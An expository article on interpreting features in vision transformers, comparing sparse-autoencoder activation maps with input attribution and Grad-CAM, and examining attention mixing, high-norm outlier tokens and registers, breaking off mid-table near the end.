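# Activation maps and input attribution as explanations of vision features

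## Vision features and the ways to explain them

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and computes an output such as a class label, a caption or a vector for image search. It does this through many layers of intermediate numbers, which nobody designed or labeled. One branch of interpretability research tries to break these numbers into features and say in ordinary words what each feature stands for. A feature here is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation is a single number, high when the feature is present and zero or close to it otherwise.

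Researchers usually explain a feature by finding the images that activate it most and highlighting where in each image the activation peaks. The highlighted picture is called an activation map. Input attribution instead works backwards from the activation to score how much each pixel or patch contributed to it. The two pictures are often similar, but in vision transformers they can differ greatly because of how these models process images.

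### Patches, tokens and self-attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, an architecture for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer takes a sequence as input, so the model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches with sides of P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. A common setting, 224 by 224 pixels with a patch side of 14, gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches.

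Each of these patches holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in ViT-Large), then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a token. Each token keeps its place in the sequence through all the layers (24 in ViT-Large), so the token for the top-left patch can still be identified near the output.

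Each layer has two steps, self-attention and then a small network called the multilayer perceptron. Self-attention computes three shorter vectors from each token i: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens j and converts the results into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1 over all j. Token i then receives the sum of a_ij v_j over all j, which is a weighted average of values from the whole image. Several such "heads" run in parallel, 16 in ViT-Large, each with its own matrices for computing queries, keys and values. The multilayer perceptron then processes each token separately, so information moves between positions only through self-attention. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

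In a convolutional neural network, the older design, each layer slides a small window of weights across the image, and the output at each position depends only on what lies inside the window. The window can be as small as 5 by 5 positions, as in the layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined in *Zoom In*. Deeper layers depend on gradually wider regions because windows stack on windows. A convolutional layer also produces a grid of activation vectors that correspond to image positions, as Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, so one can draw activation maps for both kinds of network. The two kinds of network differ in how far away the content at a grid position may have come from.

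In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the average distance between a patch and the positions its token attends to, weighted by attention, for each attention head over 5,000 images. Even the lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, and in the highest layers every head was global. A ViT token can therefore contain information from the opposite corner of the picture after a single layer.

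To classify an image, the model needs one vector for the whole picture, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any patch. It passes through the same layers as the others, and its final state represents the image. It starts out identical for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image has reached it through attention. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out that a feature that fires on the class token therefore has no patch to highlight, and its activation can only indicate which images activate it most strongly.

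### From neurons to sparse features

A token in ViT-Large is a list of 1,024 numbers, or neurons. Some neurons have a meaning of their own, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron suggest that it detects cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, rather than some subtle property they share. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network harder to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could represent 25 different connections.

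The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space (Huben, Cunningham et al., *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024). A 1,024-dimensional space has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and their overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. A single neuron is then one axis of the space, and many feature directions have a component along it. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented evidence from small language models that combinations of neurons are better units of analysis than single neurons, and vision researchers adopted the tool that finds these combinations, the sparse autoencoder.

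That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a few active features out of many. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give it in its plain form. Let x be the vector of one token at a chosen layer, with d entries. The encoder computes n feature activations from it, where n is much larger than d:

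f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix with n rows and d columns. Row k acts as the detector for feature k, since its product with the token is large when the token points in the row's direction. The learned offsets b_dec and b_enc have d and n entries. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the token:

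x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_dec is a learned matrix with d rows and n columns, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Written out, x̂ equals b_dec plus, for each feature k, its activation f_k(x) times column k of W_dec. Column k is thus the direction that feature k contributes to the token when it fires. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

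The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. S is the sparsity penalty. During training it is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations because they are never negative. The constant λ weights the penalty against the error, so a higher λ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for a ViT whose tokens have 768 entries, or 32 features per entry.

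Two SAE variants appear often in work on vision. A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another, so the first few features must give a usable reconstruction on their own and later ones refine it.

A patch-level SAE processes tokens one at a time, which matters for drawing maps. Feature k has a separate activation f_k(x_p) at every token p. The image described above has 256 patch activations per feature, plus one at the class token. The SAE doesn't mix information between positions, so if a feature's activation at one position depends on content at another, self-attention carried that content there earlier.

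The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not measure meaning, and researchers still dispute how interpretable the resulting features are. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. In CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, the best raw neuron of each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Those SAEs were trained on class tokens. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained theirs on patch tokens and found average scores from 0.0004 to 0.106, against roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for comparable SAEs on whole-image vectors. Part of that gap may come from the score, which compares entire images and so could undervalue a feature that detects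 a small detail in otherwise different images. But Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of SAE quality do not vary together as expected, so no single measure can settle how interpretable the features are.

Human raters are more favourable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues had people judge features and raw neurons without knowing which was which. Both the experts and the 16 lay participants found the features more interpretable in every layer. The raters worked from top-activating images and patches, so their judgments show whether a person can find a pattern in those examples, which may not be what drives the feature.

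### Three questions about a feature

Once an SAE has produced a feature, there are three things to ask about it, and people often run them together:

1. Where does the feature fire?
2. What in the image makes it fire?
3. What does its firing do to the model's output?

An activation map shows where in an image a feature is active. It displays each value f_k(x_p) over its patch, with no estimation involved. Input attribution is meant to show what makes the feature activate. It starts from one number, typically the activation at the token where the feature peaks, and assigns each patch a share of that number. Many attribution methods rely on the gradient, which measures how fast the number would rise or fall if each pixel changed very slightly. The resulting scores are estimates, and two methods can divide the same activation differently among the patches.

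A feature's activation map and its attribution can point to different parts of an image, but it is easy to use the map in place of the attribution. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of transformers that generate images, cuts out the patch at each feature's most strongly activated token and treats it as the feature's visual evidence. This is harmless when the feature activates at the location of its evidence. But *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows a feature it calls "Despair" whose activation peaks on bare background floor, while attribution traces that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

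Finding out how a feature affects the model's output requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues encode a token with the SAE, change the activation of feature k, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The edited token then equals the original plus the change in activation times column k of W_dec, so the SAE's errors do not affect the result. They run the rest of the model on the edited tokens and compare the output with the original. When they edited features for bird markings, the predicted species changed in the expected way. Pach and colleagues did something similar inside LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. They set one feature in its image encoder to a fixed value at every token, and the concept appeared in the written answers or disappeared from them. Results of this kind are good evidence that the model uses the feature, but they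 do not show what in a natural image would activate it, because the experimenter set the activation directly.

A single test can also address more than one of these questions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a convolutional aircraft classifier, blurring the regions that selected features highlighted weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. This links where a feature fires to the model's output. But a blur removes everything in the region, including content unrelated to the feature, so the drop measures the effect of the region and only indirectly that of the feature. The study concludes that individual features are not necessarily clean or decisive causal units.

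Activation maps and input attribution can correctly locate the evidence for a feature without showing what the feature represents. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of features that activate on nearly the same images and in nearly the same regions. When they raised and lowered each activation and decoded the edited tokens into images, one feature controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was. Because both properties are in the same pixels, highlighting those pixels with either method could not have distinguished the two features.

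## What an activation map shows and what it assumes

An activation map is a grid showing the activation f_k(x_p) of feature k at each patch position p. To overlay the grid on the image, a program enlarges it to the image's size, either by filling each patch with its value or by using bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. Interpolation makes the map look more precise than it is, because the grid still has only one value per patch.

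Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) use the map as a soft mask in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. They multiply the pixels of each patch by the feature's activation there, so patches where the feature is off turn black. Their mask for a "hen" feature left the bird visible in two pictures of hens in different styles. They call the result a spatial attribution, but it shows only where the feature fires, because no step traces an activation back to the pixels that produced it.

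### From maps to names

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used activation maps to name the units of convolutional networks automatically. They combined several image collections in which most concepts, such as colours, materials, parts and objects, had labels for individual pixels. For each unit k they found the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the labels and kept the region M_k where the map reached the threshold. Then they compared this region with the labeled region L_c of every concept c:

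IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

Both sums run over the images, and the vertical bars count pixels. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, a lenient standard. To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed human raters 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted. Among the units in a scene classifier that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the names written by people.

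This score measures whether a unit fires where the concept appears in the image. A unit that fired beside the pixels that activated it would score badly for the right concept, and could be labelled with whatever concept was at the firing location. Bau and colleagues reduced this risk by placing each activation at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the window of pixels that can affect the unit.

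Researchers who work on SAEs usually have no fixed list of concepts, so they name a feature from the examples that activate it most. Stevens and colleagues let a user select patches in an image. They sum each feature's activations over those patches, take the strongest features, and retrieve other images that activate these features most, with the active patches highlighted. One CLIP feature they examined this way fires on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes.

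Researchers also choose the examples differently, which affects what a reader can see in them. Lim and colleagues rank images by the number of patches where the feature's activation exceeds a small threshold, which favours images where the feature is active over a large area. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* ranks single positions across the whole test set and keeps the 50 strongest for each feature. *D-Scope* keeps at most one patch per image, at the token where the feature is most active. If a feature depends on two things in different parts of the image, a single patch is unlikely to show both.

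### The inference from location to evidence

To explain a feature by the patches where it fires, one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The token at position p stands for the patch at position p.
2. The feature's activation at p depends only on the token at p.
3. So the feature fires at p because of what the patch at p contains.

The claim about the feature is exactly true for a patch-level SAE, but the claim that the token stands for the patch holds only at the input. Once self-attention has mixed in information from other patches, saying that the token stands for its patch means little more than that it started from there.

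How much this matters depends on where the information the feature responds to came from. If a feature detects a texture, and the texture information came from the token's own patch, the conclusion is still correct even though the token also holds much information from elsewhere. The inference is therefore safest in early layers, in networks with small receptive fields, and for features whose activation stays on one recognizable thing.

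Han and colleagues give a rough idea of how often the location of an activation peak misleads. In each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, they inspected the first 100 SAE features and flagged those whose top patches did not match the attribution of the activation. Before layer 9 they found few, all of them class-token features. The share was highest at layer 22, at about 14%. They judged the matches by eye and treated the attribution as correct. If the counts are right, the peak's location was a fair guide for most features even in the worst layer, but a researcher with only the activation maps could not tell which features were the exceptions.

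The inference can also be inexact in a convolutional network. The aircraft study used a network whose last stage has a grid of 7 by 7 positions. For eight features, it blurred the patch at the firing location and measured the drop in the feature's activation there:

| Blurred region | Average drop in activation |
|---|---|
| Firing patch | 0.310 |
| Random other patch | 0.033 |
| 3 × 3 block around the firing patch | 1.578 |
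| 3 × 3 block around a random other patch | 0.286 |

The firing patch matters far more than a random patch of the same size, so the map points to roughly the right place. But blurring the surrounding block as well makes the drop about five times as large, so much of the evidence must lie in the neighbouring patches or in shapes that extend across several patches. The figure for random blocks is harder to interpret because some of those blocks may include the firing patch.

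### Grad-CAM and its location assumption

Grad-CAM, a common way to make heatmaps for image classifiers, also has this problem even though it uses gradients, because its locations come from activation maps. Unlike an activation map alone, it explains which places support a class score.

Grad-CAM generalizes class activation mapping (CAM), which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced for convolutional networks with a particular ending. These networks average each channel over the whole grid and then multiply the averages by a set of weights for each class. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and w_k^c the weight of channel k for class c. The score of class c is

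S^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The sums can be taken in either order, so the score is also the average over all positions of Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij. This inner sum gives one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map. When enlarged to the size of the image, the map is supposed to show which regions matter for the class.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks with other endings, where no such weights exist. They replaced each weight with the gradient of the class score y^c, averaged over the grid, and kept only the positive part of the result:

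α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

The gradient sets only the weight of each channel. Averaging the gradient over the grid discards its spatial variation, so all the spatial detail in the heatmap comes from the activations A^k. Selvaraju and colleagues justify relying on the activations on the grounds that convolutional features "naturally retain spatial information".

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that averaging the gradients gives a channel the same weight everywhere on the grid, even if the channel raises the class score when it fires at the top and lowers it when it fires at the bottom. The channel's contribution to the Grad-CAM heatmap therefore has to follow its own activation pattern or the exact reverse. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation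 by the gradient at the same position before adding up the channels. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, these products are the terms that the network adds up to get the class score, apart from a constant. In that case, HiResCAM marks exactly the grid positions that raised the score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested such heatmaps on a classifier that could not use the bottom of the image. Its last convolutional layer had a grid of 14 rows, and they fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lowest 9 rows to the rest of the network, so the bottom 24% of the pixels had no influence on the output. The right class was still among the network's top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. They then gave it 100 composite images with one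 animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part. On average, the part of the Grad-CAM heatmap over the unusable pixels had 22.7% of the norm of the whole heatmap.

HiResCAM scored zero on this measure, as it should, but it left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% could not influence the class score. The pixels in between, about 37% of the image, could influence it because the receptive fields of the upper grid rows extend down into them. HiResCAM correctly found the grid positions that the classifier used. The error came from treating each grid position as the piece of the image beneath it, and better gradients at that layer cannot correct this.

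### What counts as a feature map in a vision transformer

Grad-CAM needs a set of feature maps A^k, and in a convolutional network the choice is fairly clear once one has picked a layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six candidates in every layer of a vision transformer: the normalized tokens that enter self-attention, the attention weights, the output of each attention head, the normalized tokens that enter the multilayer perceptron, the output of the perceptron, and the sum that the layer passes on. One must also decide whether the gradient comes from the class token or from an average over the patch tokens.

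Across the 12 layers of a standard model, these options give well over 100 plausible heatmaps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues computed many of them for a picture of a terrier. Some were bright on the dog, others on its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the expected heatmap. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank when the weights came from patch tokens. Only the class token goes on to the classifier, so changes to the patch tokens at that point have little or no effect on the score.

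Wall and colleagues also audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only the original method or other methods for convolutional networks. Another 26 justified an adaptation to transformers or stated which published adaptation they followed, and between them they used 13 different methods. The sample comes from a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, readers can't tell what a transformer heatmap depicts just from the statement "we used Grad-CAM".

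The activation map of an SAE feature is much better defined than a Grad-CAM map. The SAE is trained on activations from one point in one layer, and the feature has one value per token, so there are no weights to choose. But both methods arrange the tokens in a grid and lay it over the picture. Wall and colleagues note that this step makes its own assumption, which may fail for tokens that have exchanged a lot of information through attention.

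### In what sense the map is correlational

Han and colleagues describe activation peaks as correlational evidence, and Kim and colleagues write that the map of a non-localized feature supports "only a correlational reading". The word "correlational" is easy to misunderstand here, because the map itself is not statistical. For a given image and model, f_k(x_p) is the exact result of a fixed calculation. The link from token to activation is also causal in the simple sense that if one edits the token, the SAE's formula gives the new activation.

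Inferring what makes a feature fire from its top examples relies on correlation. A person sees the same kind of thing under most of the peaks and concludes that it makes the feature fire, but other things may be present just as regularly, in the same patch or elsewhere in the image. In the aircraft study, one feature fires mainly on rear landing gear, but all 50 of its strongest patches come from Boeing 737s, so they cannot show whether it detects landing gear in general or something particular to the 737. Similarly, Kim and colleagues describe a feature whose top patches come from scenes with armoured knights. The patches did not show whether the feature depended on the armour or the setting, but attribution pointed to the metal.

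Choosing better examples makes the correlation more informative. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and they checked that it stays off for Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. They also looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The closest feature also fired on Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Someone who had looked only at Brazilian pictures would have misnamed it. Testing related images and finding the strongest activations across a dataset can both rule out a bad explanation with little effort, but neither shows which pixels caused the activation.

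The weaker claim that a feature tends to fire in images of a certain kind does not depend on where the activation peaks, so it can be sound even if the highlighted patches are misleading. This claim is enough for tasks such as finding similar images.

### The case for activation maps

Activation maps take little compute, because one pass of an image through the model and the SAE gives the maps of all features. Gradient attribution needs a backward pass for each activation being explained, which Han and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. A researcher with tens of thousands of features can draw activation maps for all of them and save attribution for the features whose maps make no sense.

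The map also needs no baseline, so two people who use the same model and SAE will get the same numbers. Some attribution methods measure a patch's contribution against a reference input, such as a black image, and changing the reference can change the result.

The best argument for activation maps is that they show where a feature is available to later layers, which attribution cannot show. When feature k is active at position p, the token there contains the feature's decoder direction, and later layers that receive the token can use it. For example, removing the "Despair" feature from the model's internal state would require editing the token on the bare floor, not those on the pills. Only the activation map can locate that token.

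An experiment by Stevens and colleagues shows that where a feature fires can matter for the output. They suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2, then ran the rest of the model and a small classifier that labels each patch. The labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed. The set-up favours this result, because only one attention layer followed the edit and the classifier labels each patch from its own token. But in tasks of this kind, such as segmentation, a feature has its effect largely where it fires.

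A later layer does not necessarily use every feature available to it, and the peak can be a poor summary of the map. The aircraft classifier averages over all 49 grid positions before predicting a class. In the study, suppressing a feature only at its strongest position lowered the score of the correct class by 0.007 on average. Suppressing it at all 49 positions lowered the score by 0.098, about 14 times as much, but still never changed the predicted class.

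## Why a feature can fire away from its evidence

If a feature fires over a bare patch of floor because of pills elsewhere in the image, self-attention must already have carried information about the pills into the token for that patch of floor.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measured how much a model gains from this exchange by training small vision transformers on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The standard version classified 78.2% of the validation images correctly, compared with 69.2% for a version without attention, which processes each patch alone and averages the results. Without attention, the predictions from a single image's patches often covered more than 50 classes. Attention made these predictions more uniform, which suggests that even tokens over the background receive information about the object.

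### How attention moves information

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as an operation that reads from one token and writes to another. They studied small language models, but vision transformers use the same operation. If x_j is token j as it enters the layer, the head adds this vector to token i:

Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

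The matrix W_V turns token j into its value v_j, and W_O turns the result back into a vector with the same dimension as the token. The weights a_ij determine which tokens the head copies from, while the product W_O W_V determines which part of their content it copies and along which directions of token i it writes the copy.

The copy then stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. Each head works with a small part of the token, 64 dimensions out of 1,024 in ViT-Large, so different heads can write along different directions without interfering with one another. Halfway through the network, a token can hold the content of its own patch and copies of content from many others.

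### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches, A, B, C and D, and only A shows any of the object that a feature detects. The evidence in the four patches is 4, 0, 0 and 0. One attention head copies this number between the tokens. Token D attends 0.75 to A and 0.25 to itself, and each of the other tokens attends 0.25 to every patch. The mixed evidence is then

- at D: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3
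- at A, B and C: 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 1

The feature's activation is ReLU(mixed evidence − 0.5).

| Patch | Own evidence | Mixed evidence | Activation | Activation with A erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

The activation map is brightest at D, which contains no evidence, and A looks the same as B and C. But erasing A turns the feature off everywhere, because the mixed evidence falls to 0 at every token. In a real model, erasing A would also change the attention weights, but that doesn't matter here because any weighted average of zeros is zero.

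The example leaves out the residual connection. A real layer would add the copied evidence to what each token already holds, so token A would keep its original 4. The example therefore assumes that the head writes its copy along a separate direction and that the feature reads only this direction. If the feature read the original and the copy equally, the totals would be 5, 1, 1 and 3, the activations would be 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the peak would be back at A. So whether a feature fires at its evidence depends on which directions it reads as well as on how much mixing has occurred.

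Later layers can copy the same evidence again. If token B attends only to D in the next layer, it receives 3 units of evidence that all originally came from A. A single layer's attention weights are therefore no more reliable than the activation map for locating the evidence.

In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) built a medical image classifier that adds up the contributions of its last-layer patch tokens. Each token's contribution to the class score is exact, but they note that an influential token's information may have come from a different part of the image. They therefore trained a second network to estimate which input patches supplied that information. They describe the result as an approximate attribution that does not guarantee the true causal contributions.

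### When the firing patch directs the evidence

If the attention weights are fixed, patch D plays no part in its own activation. But in a transformer, the weight a_DA depends partly on D's query, which the model computes from D's own token. Something in patch D, such as a plain texture, may be why its token attends so strongly to A.

If we change patch D's content so that its token attends 0.25 to every patch, as the other tokens do, its mixed evidence falls from 3 to 1 and its activation from 2.5 to 0.5. The change removes 80% of the activation, even though D never contained any evidence of the object.

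Two reasonable tests would therefore give different answers about D. If we follow only the copied values, all of the activation at D comes from A. If we change one patch at a time and measure the activation at D, changing A lowers it by 2.5 and changing D lowers it by 2. Patch D matters because it determines how much of A's evidence arrives, so the second test does not show that the feature detects whatever is in D.

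Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note that attention moves information conditionally. They explain the attention pattern itself through interactions between features, and add these explanations to graphs that trace how features influence one another.

### How much of its own patch a token keeps

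Although every token can receive information from the whole image, many tokens continue to describe their own patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that activation patterns in deep layers still follow the layout of the image, even for individual channels, and look somewhat like maps of the important regions. Its experiments indicate that the tokens mix thoroughly only in the last layer, after which every patch contains the same information.

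The residual connection helps to explain why most SAE features in CLIP fire where their evidence is, even in late layers. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of what each layer adds to a token with the size of what the token already holds. Patch tokens changed mostly in the early layers, while the class token changed mostly in the later ones.

A token that hardly changes overall can still gain a new feature. A feature corresponds to one direction in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, so an attention head can add enough along that direction to activate the feature while barely changing the token as a whole. Measurements of whole tokens can therefore help us judge how far to trust activation maps in general, but not whether to trust the map of a particular feature.

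### High-norm tokens in the background

Some tokens lose most of the information about their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) found them while investigating bright spots in the attention maps of several vision transformers, often on uniform background. In DINOv2, the tokens at these spots had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of other tokens.

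"Vision Transformers Need Registers" studied these outlier tokens mainly in the giant version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers. It classed tokens with a norm above 150 as outliers, which made up 2.37% of the total. Outliers became distinct around layer 15, and only after a third of the training. Among six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They appeared at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, where losing one patch's content would do little harm.

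To find out what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a single token. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Predicted property | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
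| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

Outlier tokens were also worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing the pixels of their patches. So a token over empty sky could contain information about the type of an aircraft elsewhere in the image but comparatively little about the sky. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse those patches' tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

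A replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), supports most of this but shows that it depends on the model. It repeated the classification test on the giant DINOv2 and got 50.0% on ImageNet from ordinary tokens and 68.3% from outliers, a much larger gap than in the original study. It also found outliers in smaller models, including the base version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The small DINOv2 had no real outliers, and its highest-norm tokens were hardly better for classification than the rest, at 57.0% against 55.6%. *SinkPruner* (2026) documents outliers in the vision encoders of newer models that process both images and text, again mostly in repetitive regions without meaningful content.

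### What determines where the outliers appear

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the part of the model that creates the outliers. They tracked token norms through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images and saw the outliers appear right after the multilayer perceptron of layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons had consistently high activations, and these fired at all the outlier positions. The class token began to attend strongly to the outliers only after they had formed.

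To test whether such neurons set the outliers' positions, Jiang and colleagues selected the ten with the highest average activation at outlier positions. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the chosen tokens, even when those tokens formed the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the neurons control where the outliers appear, and it shows that the model can keep this information in almost any token.

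Without such an edit, the position depends on the context. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, with the second crop shifted by one patch. The shared patches had identical pixels, but their positions in the grid and some of their surroundings differed. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the class token's attention to ordinary tokens moved by 1.3 patches on average between the crops, while its attention to outliers moved by 4.4. Some of this gap is expected, because attention concentrated on a few tokens can move further than attention spread over many. But the heatmaps also show outliers jumping to different patches after the one-patch shift.

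Ro and colleagues connect the outliers directly to SAE features. They used their Contextual Dependency Score to separate the features whose activation maps changed most between crops from those whose maps stayed in place. In ViT-L/14, the unstable features averaged an activation of 171.6 on outlier tokens and 2.7 on ordinary ones, while the stable features averaged 25.4 and 52.4. The division was less clear in a version of the model with higher input resolution, where the stable features also fired more on outliers than on ordinary tokens.

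A feature that fires on outlier tokens will therefore have a bright spot on a wall or a patch of sky, and a slightly different crop of the image may move the spot. The feature may represent the whole scene, even though someone looking at the highlighted patches would think it represents plain backgrounds.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input sequence for this purpose. Like the class token, a register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image and doesn't correspond to an image patch. The model can use it in every layer, and users discard it at the output. Models trained with registers had no outliers among their patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the researchers used four in most experiments.

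DINOv2's patch tokens also became more useful for locating objects, raising its score on one test of finding objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4. OpenCLIP's score on the same test fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps do not guarantee better localization.

Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar effect without retraining. They added one token filled with zeros to a trained model and used the neuron edit to move the outliers into it. The attention maps became as clean as those of a model trained with registers. In the large DINOv2, a linear probe on this untrained register reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an original outlier, while a probe on a token from the centre of the image reached 73.3%. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the outliers, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model depends on the outliers.

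Registers remove one cause of misleading maps, but they don't stop attention from mixing information. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined what the class token attends to in the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. In the two smaller models it attended mainly to patches, and in the two larger ones more to registers. When they restricted attention in that layer to patches, the smaller models' output was almost equivalent to their normal output. For the giant model, using only registers came closer to the normal output than using only patches. In one example from that model, the attention map over the patches looked clean, but the vector that the class token collected from them was unrelated to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009).

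Lappe and Giese also address a dispute about whether high-norm tokens contain any information about the particular image. In the giant model, the register with the highest norm is nearly identical across images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few enormous entries dominate this comparison, and the model scales them down before attention, so the smaller entries can still differ from image to image. This is compatible with linear probes succeeding on such tokens.

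Designers have since begun to treat registers as useful in themselves. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes sequences of images, collects information in each image's registers, exchanges it between images through those registers, and then keeps the registers for later tasks.

### Do registers and high-norm tokens hold different features?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2. The register tokens came from the version of the model with registers. The high-norm tokens were the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norm in the version without them. A vision-language model described the nine patches that activated each feature most. Register features were more often associated with high-level concepts, and features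 of high-norm tokens with texture and background.

The researchers then set the five most active features to zero, decoded the edited tokens, and measured how much the model's representation of the image changed. As a check, they did the same with the five least active features:

| Source of the features | Drop in similarity, top five removed | Drop in similarity, bottom five removed |
|---|---|---|
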